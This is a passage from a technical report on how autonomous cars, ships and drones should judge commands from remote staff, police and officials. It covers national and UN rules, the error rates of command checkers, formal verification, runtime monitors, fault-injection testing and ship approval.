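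Much of the rest concerns the driver's ability to judge consequences. The workstation must show the car's path and its stopping distance, which is the sum of the distances covered while the driver reacts, while signals travel and while the car brakes. At 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a total signal delay of 0.2 seconds gives

13.9 + 2.8 + 12.1 = 28.8 metres

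The delay accounts for about a tenth of this. It is the only part that a driver sitting in the car would not have, which is presumably why the ordinance regulates it so closely. The time for the picture to reach the driver's screen and the time for a command to reach the car's controls may together take up to 0.2 seconds. If they take longer, the workstation must calculate a lower speed at which the car covers no more ground during the delay than it did before:

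adjusted speed = present speed × 0.2 / total delay

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h would have to slow to 40 km/h. If the delay persists at that speed, the ordinance requires a new calculation, which gives 32 km/h. Taken literally, this rule would bring the car below 10 km/h after eight rounds, even though the delay never got worse. The intention may be to get a car with a persistently poor connection off the road gradually.

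The calculation limits speed in much the same way as the filter by Schimpe and colleagues, except that the driver has to slow the car, taking the surrounding traffic into account. This avoids sudden braking in front of a truck but relies on a driver whose information arrives late.

A German remote driver working with the median round-trip delay of Waymo's American centres, about 300 milliseconds, would have to slow from 50 km/h to 33 km/h. The limit doesn't apply to remote assistance, but it sets a legal figure for remote driving of the kind that Senator Markey's office found missing in the United States.

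The workstation also monitors the remote driver, who must pass a breath test for alcohol before each shift. If the driver leaves the seat, or stops paying attention and ignores a warning, the car must stop safely. Passengers and the remote driver each have an emergency stop button. After any such stop, remote driving may resume only once someone has found and fixed the cause.

This division between the Act and the ordinance broadly follows the test Shi and colleagues proposed, since a supervisor's order passes through the car's planning software and a remote driver's steering largely bypasses it. But software can check steering too, as the filters for remote drivers do. German lawmakers could have required at least a warning when the predicted path leads into oncoming traffic.

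They may get evidence on whether that is needed. The keeper of each remotely driven car must fund or carry out independent research on how its operation affects road safety and the remote driver, with annual reports and a final one after 36 months. It would be useful if these reports included how often emergency braking went against the driver's commands, and whether the system or the driver was right.

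### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a global technical regulation that provides a common basis for national rules, including in countries such as the United States. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

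Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect on 30 January 2027. Individual countries can still decline to apply it.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case (session records in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

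Remote commands get little attention in the draft rules. The draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination, according to a submission summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The submission proposes adding definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in a second version. The drafting group seems to acknowledge the gap, because GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* shows that the group lists remote assistance among the subjects the original rules do not address.

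A manufacturer's safety case could still cover the danger of a bad remote command, and a good safety case should. But two manufacturers could handle the same command differently and both gain approval. One might show that its cars refuse unsafe paths, and the other that its remote staff rarely suggest them. Countries that recognise each other's approvals would then have both kinds of car on their roads. Germany's number 5 covers less than a full safety case, but it gives an approval authority a definite requirement to test.

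The European Commission (2022) issued the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and a later amendment brings them closer to the UN framework. This alignment makes cars easier to sell across borders, but it won't fill the gap on remote assistance until the UN rules do.

### Orders from the police

Police officers and firefighters often need a car to do something that its normal rules forbid, and they usually can't send it a digital message. The UN group is working on guidance for this. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* calls for automated driving systems to have strategies to detect and respond to instructions such as to pull over, move out of the way, avoid a particular road or not overtake. An officer might give these instructions with lights, sirens, signs or a loudspeaker.

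Under the proposal, the system doesn't have to carry out a command by driving the car itself. A remote person could step in, or the officer could drive. A follow-up, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would clarify that switching the system off is an appropriate response if that allows some other means of compliance. This makes sense when another driver is immediately available. But if an officer tells an empty car to clear the road for an ambulance, switching off and waiting for help makes things worse because the car still blocks the road.

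Germany's general traffic regulations, the StVO, offer a better model for handling a dangerous police order. Road users must follow an officer's signals over all other rules, but they still have a duty of care. Since the Road Traffic Act requires driverless vehicles to follow the traffic rules that apply to drivers, they should treat an officer's signals the same way. If an officer waves a driverless car through a red light while a pedestrian is crossing in front of it, the car should wait for the pedestrian and then go.

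The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies running driverless heavy trucks to certify that remote staff will comply with an officer's commands during a traffic stop or inspection. Staff must also not make the truck move unless an officer directs it. The rule protects an inspector under the trailer, who could be killed if a remote assistant decided the truck was free to go.

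### California's emergency messages

Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, has let emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area by sending the manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message". The message identifies the location and how long cars should stay away. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

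Two minutes is a short time for the manufacturer, but a car travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in it. A car that was well outside the area when the message arrived could therefore be in the middle of it when the manufacturer passes the order on. A manufacturer that can pass the order on in ten seconds should do so.

The message can arrive by any commonly available means of communication, and section 38751 does not specify how the company should verify it. A forged message could clear every robotaxi from a district. Officials who want to use the system must notify the manufacturer, which then has 30 business days to give them the information they need. That would be a good time to agree on how officials will prove their identity.

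Officials can also give orders about a single car. The manufacturer must have a telephone line that a remote operator answers within 30 seconds, and most driverless vehicles other than heavy trucks need a voice link for people nearby. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

These powers can produce contradictory orders. A dispatcher might send a message to clear a street while a firefighter there tells one car to stay because its wheels are next to a hose. Section 38751 doesn't rank the two orders. The firefighter can see the hose, so the car should normally follow the firefighter, and the remote operator should tell the dispatcher. Companies would benefit from agreeing on this with the emergency services in advance.

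### When leaving at once is dangerous

A car inside the area may have no safe way out. Suppose there is a gas leak and people are hurrying out of a building, passing on both sides of a parked robotaxi. The car would have to push through the crowd to leave immediately.

An earlier draft of the state's rules (California DMV, 2025) would have made this harder to resolve by prohibiting driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency allowed travel to resume. Read literally, that would have banned even driving out of the area. The California DMV (2026) dropped the ban and instead required the manufacturer to issue the direction. The Vehicle Code requires the direction to be sent within two minutes but sets no deadline for each car to leave.

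That leaves room for the robotaxi to wait until the crowd has passed. The testing rules also allow an automated system to depart from traffic law when necessary to make its occupants or others safer. But neither text expressly permits a car to delay leaving, so a company worried about penalties might program its cars to leave as fast as possible. An explicit statement that cars should leave "as soon as they can do so safely" would remove that incentive.

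The danger may also be to someone who isn't in the car yet. A robotaxi might be one minute from picking up a person with a broken leg who is trying to get away from the leak. Turning round would comply with the message but leave that person behind. Software can't easily judge this, but it can alert a remote operator, who can call the dispatcher and ask whether to make the pickup.

The message can also create a traffic jam. Each manufacturer can spread its own cars over several exits, but it may not know where its competitors' cars are going. If three companies each choose the shortest route, their cars could fill the same street just as fire engines arrive. Emergency officials are the only people who deal with all the companies, so they are best placed to name the streets that must stay clear. In return, companies should report any cars that can't get out.

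The federal government may eventually offer advice on such problems. NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving in July 2026 and may add a chapter on dealing with emergency responders, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance* (2026). The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard instead of listing how a car should respond to each command. To count as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. It isn't travelling autonomously if a person is watching it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a company can't meet the standard by having remote staff ready to correct the vehicle's mistakes.

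Ministers must prepare a statement of safety principles that defines "safely" more closely. The Act requires them to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on what the statement should contain. At that time, it planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to help prepare for deployment in the United Kingdom.

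The Act has no explicit equivalent of Germany's number 5, but its standard of a careful and competent driver could lead to the same result. If a passenger asked to get out on a level crossing, such a driver would drive on and stop somewhere else. Nor would they reverse down a slip road because someone on the phone suggested it. The standard also covers questions of fact and downstream effects, which the German wording may not.

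Like "good seamanship" at sea, the standard is easier to apply after the event than before it. The safety principles would be more useful for judging commands if they included a few worked examples, such as a police order that conflicts with a passenger's safety.

### Who may command a car and when it may refuse

The table compares these rules. The entry on UN guidance describes a proposal, and the last column shows only what the rules state expressly.

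| Who gives the command | What the vehicle must check | Whether it may or must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: technical supervisor ordering a manoeuvre | Whether the manoeuvre would endanger people | Must refuse and enter a minimal risk condition |
| Germany: supervisor or passenger deactivating the car | Where it can stop most safely | May not refuse |
| Germany: remote driver steering the car | Connection, system faults and the edge of its approved area | No general duty to refuse, but it must have emergency braking and stop after certain faults |
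| Germany: police officer directing traffic | Whether it can comply with due care | Must obey, but keeps its duty of care |
| UN proposal: police officer or similar official | Whether someone is giving it an instruction | Must respond, but may leave compliance to a person |
| California: official clearing an area | Nothing specified | No express right to refuse, and no deadline for each car to leave |
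| California: official directing one car through a remote operator | Nothing specified | No express right to refuse |
| Britain: passenger or remote operator | Nothing specified for commands, but the car must travel safely and legally | No express rule |

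## Testing and proving that the assessment works

Software that assesses commands can err by carrying out a harmful command or by refusing a sound one. Developers need to measure these errors separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show the rate of either. If one command in 10,000 is harmful, software that obeys every command is right 99.99% of the time but stops no harmful commands.

### Why 99% accuracy is too low

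Suppose instead that a checker correctly judges 99% of harmful commands and 99% of sound ones. The table shows the results for a million commands.

| | Carried out | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful commands | 1 | 99 |
| 999,900 sound commands | 989,901 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 refusals, or about 1%, are justified. A control centre that sends 1,000 commands a day would get about ten refusals a day, but a justified one only about every ten days. If operators learned to expect mistaken refusals and overrode 90% of all refusals without checking them, the checker would prevent about 10 of the 100 harmful commands instead of 99, although its measured accuracy would be the same.

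Operators could also trust the checker too much, but in this example that would do less damage. If they became careless and sent twice as many harmful commands, two per million would get through instead of one, compared with 100 without a checker.

For half of all refusals to be justified, the checker could wrongly refuse no more than about one sound command in 10,000. A slower second check of the refused commands could achieve this. If it is also right 99% of the time, it would confirm 98 of the 99 justified refusals and only about 100 of the 9,999 mistaken ones, but one more harmful command would be carried out. The benefit would be smaller if both checks relied on the same radar, as it is when two remote agents look at the same video.

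### Proving a decision procedure

Testing covers only the situations that someone tries, whereas model checking can prove that software has a certain property in every situation its formal description allows. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) distinguishes two versions, in which a checking program works through either every possible behaviour of a model of the software or every path that the actual code can take. Checking the code removes the risk that the model differs from it, but the checking program must be able to find all the paths.

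In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used model checking on an agent, a program that reasons from explicit beliefs and goals. Their case study involved uncrewed aircraft. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a separate planner gave the agent several candidate plans, each labelled with any collision it would cause and any rule of the air it would break. The agent used an ethical policy to rank the plans by the principles they violated. The researchers proved that the agent chose a plan that violated a principle only if every other available plan was worse.

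Simplified, the property looks like this:

G( selects p ⇒ B(p is no less ethical than q) ) for every other available plan q

Here G again means "always", and B means "the agent believes". The B matters because Dennis and colleagues claim only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner failed to label a plan that leads to a collision, the agent could choose that plan without violating the proven property. On the ship ordered to turn east, such an agent would accept 090° if its prediction software missed the other ship. Fisher acknowledged in a talk that verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

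Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a similar proof for a robot that can step between a person and a danger. The robot's governor ranks two or three possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect people, obey orders and protect itself. For each pair of tasks, the checking program tried all three possibilities under each law: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Three tasks make three pairs, which gives 27 combinations for one law and 19,683 for all three. The program can check all of these, but it could not check every arrangement of ships, people and weather that might lead to them. The researchers therefore left sensing and prediction out of the proof and supplied the comparisons directly.

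### Proving the wrong thing

Software can also correctly follow a badly chosen rule. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart home that would not evacuate its residents from a fire at night. Its software followed the principle of double effect, which, among other things, forbids using a harmful effect as the means to a good one. The designers had given the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. The residents needed light to find their way out, so the evacuation depended on the small harm of switching on the lights, and the software ruled out the evacuation.

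A ship could fail in the same way if its designers counted fuel as a harm and applied this principle. It might refuse to turn away from a collision because the turn would burn fuel. Proving that the software follows the principle would only confirm that the ship will refuse.

Dennis and Fisher argue that asking the people affected to approve the rules is not enough, because many would have missed the problem with the lights. They recommend also checking scenarios in which the right answer is clear. For example, the house should always evacuate its residents during a fire, day or night. The fault occurs only when the residents need the lights, so a single test in daylight could have missed it. For the ordered ship, a useful property to check would be that it never accepts a course predicted to bring it within a mile of another vessel while a safer course is available.

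Developers can run these checks in advance. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a tool that examines the code an agent will actually run. The tool works offline, so it doesn't slow the agent down. If someone changed the ship's rules during a voyage, the developers would need to repeat the proof before anyone relied on it.

### Monitoring a complex planner

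Nobody can examine every path through a large neural network that plans routes, so runtime assurance uses a small monitor to supervise the planner. In a common design called Simplex, the planner is in control during normal operation, and the monitor switches to a simpler, verified backup controller when the planner is about to break a safety limit. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, but not the planner.

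ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that the standard's first version grew out of work on certifying Simplex designs, and that the second version allows alternatives that filter commands. Such a filter can correct a course slightly where a Simplex monitor would take control from the planner.

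Even the backup can be a neural network if the monitor checks each path it proposes and the aircraft keeps the last safe path in reserve, as cars do in Pek and colleagues' framework. Engineers then have less software to prove correct.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) points out that the standard deals with one drone at a time and has no way to tell the rest of a swarm why a drone switched to its backup. It proposes a monitor on separate hardware that also reports the drone's condition so that the swarm can replan. A remote operator needs the same information.

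### What the monitor needs to know

Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. It is flying towards it at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to respond, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to respond and 50 to brake, so the monitor must switch to the backup at least 60 metres before the boundary:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 60 metres

The rule is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works, but it relies on the drone's measured position. If satellite navigation places the drone 30 metres further back than it really is, the monitor switches 30 metres late and the drone stops 30 metres beyond the boundary, even though both the monitor and the backup worked as proved. Adding 30 metres to the switching distance would prevent this, but the engineers would have to know that errors could be that large.

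According to *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), systems often fail because their requirements were incomplete or their surroundings no longer match what the designers assumed, even when the code is correct. A monitor can check some of these assumptions during the flight. The drone's monitor could make a second position estimate from speed and heading, and switch to the backup early if the two estimates differ by more than 5 metres. This protects against an unreliable position estimate, but not against an outdated map that puts the boundary in the wrong place.

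The backup also needs a safe manoeuvre to switch to. A drone may be able to circle until someone takes over, but a loaded ship in a channel cannot.

### Giving faulty commands on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors to see how a system copes. Engineers have mostly introduced errors into sensors, software and hardware. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, introduced them into the commands given to a simulated car. The car had to pass certain checkpoints and reach a goal while avoiding restricted areas and staying within a fuel budget. The faulty commands made it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste so much fuel that it could not finish. Many of these commands posed no immediate danger of a crash.

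Tsai and Hariri propose a checker that predicts several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the car would stay safe and could still complete its mission. Otherwise, a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane. They compared this design with several other methods, using 108 simulated runs for each.

| What the software checked | Missions completed | Faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
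|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Driving safety only (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, in the present state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission rules, several steps ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

In the third row, checking only the present state detected many faults but didn't help the car complete more missions, because the fallback usually came too late. Predicting one step ahead raised the completion rate to 52% and four steps raised it to 72%, but eight steps added only about one more percentage point.

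The comparison with Simplex is less impressive than it looks, because that monitor had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas and could hardly have detected faults involving them. The results are good evidence that a collision check doesn't protect against other harmful commands, but the size of the improvement depends on which faults the researchers chose to inject.

In all 30 of the proposed method's failed runs, the fallback activated but was not enough. In 24 of them, the car also failed on driving safety. Slowing down in its lane was apparently a poor response in dense traffic, which contributed to 21 of the failures. Testers therefore need to follow what happens after a refusal instead of counting every refusal of a faulty command as a success.

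Tsai and Hariri also measured how often their checker refused sound commands. The rate was 8% when it predicted four steps ahead, 11% at six steps and 2% at eight. This uneven pattern may be due to chance, because the mission results could have come from as few as six runs per setting. If the true rate were 8% and one command in 10,000 were harmful, at most about one refusal in 800 would be justified.

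### Late, conflicting and misleading commands

Tsai and Hariri's faulty commands arrived on time and did not contradict one another. The table lists a fuller set of suggested tests, which use the two ships and the one-mile minimum from the earlier sections.

| Test | What the ship receives | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | An order to turn to 090° | Query, alter or refuse it |
| Late | The same order, 12 minutes after it was sent | Discard it or predict its effects again |
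| Conflicting | 090° from the traffic service and 000° from the remote operator | Keep clear, ask the master which to follow and tell both senders |
| Misleading | A false report that the other ship has turned west | Compare it with radar before relying on it |
| Sound | An order to turn to 120° | Obey without delay |

A ship that refused every command would score well if the last test were left out. Each test of a faulty command also needs a matching run without the fault. *BT-Agent* (2026) tests robots this way, using the same tasks and settings with and without injected faults. Some of its faults are false reports of success, such as a robot reporting that it has arrived when it has stopped short. Ships should also be tested with false reports. If the autopilot reports that a turn is complete while the ship is still swinging, the software may predict the next order's effects from the wrong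 heading.

Testers can also search for dangerous combinations instead of choosing them by hand. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a search for routes of two other ships that make a collision-avoidance system fail. A tester could search the timing of orders in the same way. If the order to turn to 090° reaches the ship one minute late, the ships pass 0.29 miles apart, and if it is an hour late, they pass 1.25 miles apart. A tester who tried only these two delays would miss the collision at 12 minutes, which a search that kept moving towards smaller distances would find.

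A tester can avoid putting another crew at risk at sea by adding an imaginary vessel to the ship's radar data and then ordering the ship to turn towards it. The ship's real engine and rudder respond, so the test can reveal errors in the motion model that a simulation might share. It doesn't test the radar itself, which needs separate trials with real targets. The boat trials by Paine and colleagues included a crewed boat that deliberately broke the collision rules, but this tested the response to another vessel's behaviour rather than to bad orders.

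### How many tests are enough

A long run of successful tests can still leave a high failure rate possible. If software fails with probability p in each test, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs enough tests that software with that failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

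(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

If one test fails, the tester needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim. 108 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.7%.

A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each receive 20 commands a day would collect 30,000 sound commands in about half a day. A single ship that receives 50 orders a day would need 600 days. If one command in 10,000 is harmful, even the robotaxi fleet would need almost 14 years to receive 30,000 harmful ones. Developers therefore have to invent harmful commands and inject them to measure how often their software carries them out, and the measured rate is only as realistic as those commands.

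The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 300 times each with tiny changes in speed, the 30,000 results may provide little more evidence than 100 would. Searching for scenarios that cause failures is very useful for finding faults to fix, but those scenarios are not a fair sample of real use, so developers need a separate random sample to estimate how often the software fails.

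A software update raises a further problem because the old results apply to the previous version. Repeating every test in simulation is feasible. At one minute per run, 100 computers could finish 30,000 runs in five hours. But if the simulator never includes glare or a faulty radar, even a million runs would provide little evidence of how the software handles them.

### Approving an autonomous ship

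IMO's MASS Code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap:

1. The company develops a preliminary design and a high-level risk assessment.
2. The maritime authority reviews the design, a fuller risk assessment and a plan for testing.
3. The company carries out the tests and simulations.
4. The authority gives final approval.
5. The ship operates under any conditions set during approval.

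The test plan from the second step matters most for harmful commands. Under paragraph 2.7.4 of the Code's first annex, the plan should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing". That wording clearly covers a heading of 400 degrees or an order that arrives late. It may not cover a harmful order to turn to 090° that is correctly formatted and comes from an authorized sender. An authority could settle this by asking for tests with valid but harmful orders.

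Chapter 9 calls for simulation and for tests of the components, their integration, and the whole system. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before the ship is certified. These scenarios are a good opportunity to measure how often operators override justified refusals, which can't be measured by testing the software alone.

IMO recommends model tests or simulations before a full-scale test, but not as a replacement for it. Nobody could carry out 30,000 full-scale trials of a cargo ship, so a sensible plan would run large numbers of tests in simulation and choose full-scale trials that check whether the simulator predicts the ship's movements correctly.

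Full-scale trials have to take place at sea, so chapter 5 allows an authority to issue a provisional certificate for them. The company must first have tested the individual systems, and the authority must have accepted any simulation results. The certificate limits the ship to a set area and period. Chapter 6 also calls for extra protection during the trials, such as a mode of operation other than the one planned for the finished ship. For instance, a ship designed to sail without a crew could carry one. But an experienced officer on board might stop harmful orders before they reach the software, so the trials should record which orders the officer stopped.

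The finished ship needs a safety certificate, and its control centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Inspections follow every year and after major changes, which may include software updates that affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. Changing one limit, such as the minimum passing distance, could change which commands the ship accepts, even though it might not seem major. Companies should therefore repeat the command tests after any change to these limits.

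### Safety cases and remote helpers' mistakes

For road vehicles, the new United Nations rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's safety case. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "a wrong answer from a remote helper will not cause the car to pass a stopped school bus". The manufacturer explains step by step why the claim is true and provides evidence for each step. An assessor can reject the case because one step is weak, even if the car has a good overall record.

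Because the rules do not yet address remote assistance, a manufacturer might leave remote helpers' mistakes out of its safety case, which could make the case seriously incomplete. Suppose a fleet sends its helpers 2,000 safety-related questions a day and 1% of the answers are wrong. Nine-tenths of the questions are about where to drive, and the cars' own checks catch 95% of the bad paths. The other tenth are questions of fact, and the cars accept every answer.

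| Type of question | Asked per day | Wrong answers | Wrong answers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to drive | 1,800 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Questions of fact | 200 | 2 | 2 |

The questions of fact make up only a tenth of the questions but would cause more than two-thirds of the mistakes that reach the road. Waymo's tests of unsafe path suggestions would not detect factual mistakes like the wrong answer in Austin.

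A good safety case would include the helpers' error rate for each type of question, measured by giving them recorded scenes with known answers. It would also show how often the car acts on a wrong answer. The manufacturer should keep measuring both once the car is in use, because helpers may behave differently with real requests than in a test.

### Records of why a machine obeyed

After an accident, a log that contains only "090° received, 090° executed" leaves out the most important part. Investigators need to establish whether the software failed to predict the close pass, or predicted it and judged it acceptable. The first would call for better prediction and the second for a different limit. To distinguish them, a ship or car needs to record:

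- the original command, its sender, and when it was sent and received
- how the software interpreted it
- the sensor data, map and motion model behind the prediction
- the predicted results of obeying and of the alternatives
- the rule or limit that decided the matter, and the software version
- any warning, reply or override, and what the machine then did

When a remote helper gives an answer, the record should also include the exact question and the pictures on the helper's screen. In the Austin case, those pictures would help show whether the agent misread signals that were clearly visible or couldn't see them clearly. The car's own estimates before and after the answer would also help, because they would show how much weight the software gave to the "No".

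The IMO wants ships to log their operations and protect their data during an accident, and it wants control centres to keep their records in tamper-proof storage. Ships must also meet the existing rules for voyage data recorders, the maritime equivalent of an aircraft's black box.

The ship and the control centre need synchronised clocks. In the earlier shoal example, if the two clocks differed by 20 seconds, investigators might not be able to tell whether the master had the full 30 seconds to take control or only 10.

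Companies should also keep some records of commands that caused no trouble. A dangerous order may do no damage because another ship happens to turn away, so it would not appear in an accident file. Developers could replay a random sample of accepted commands, with better information about where everyone was, to estimate how often their software accepts orders it should have questioned.
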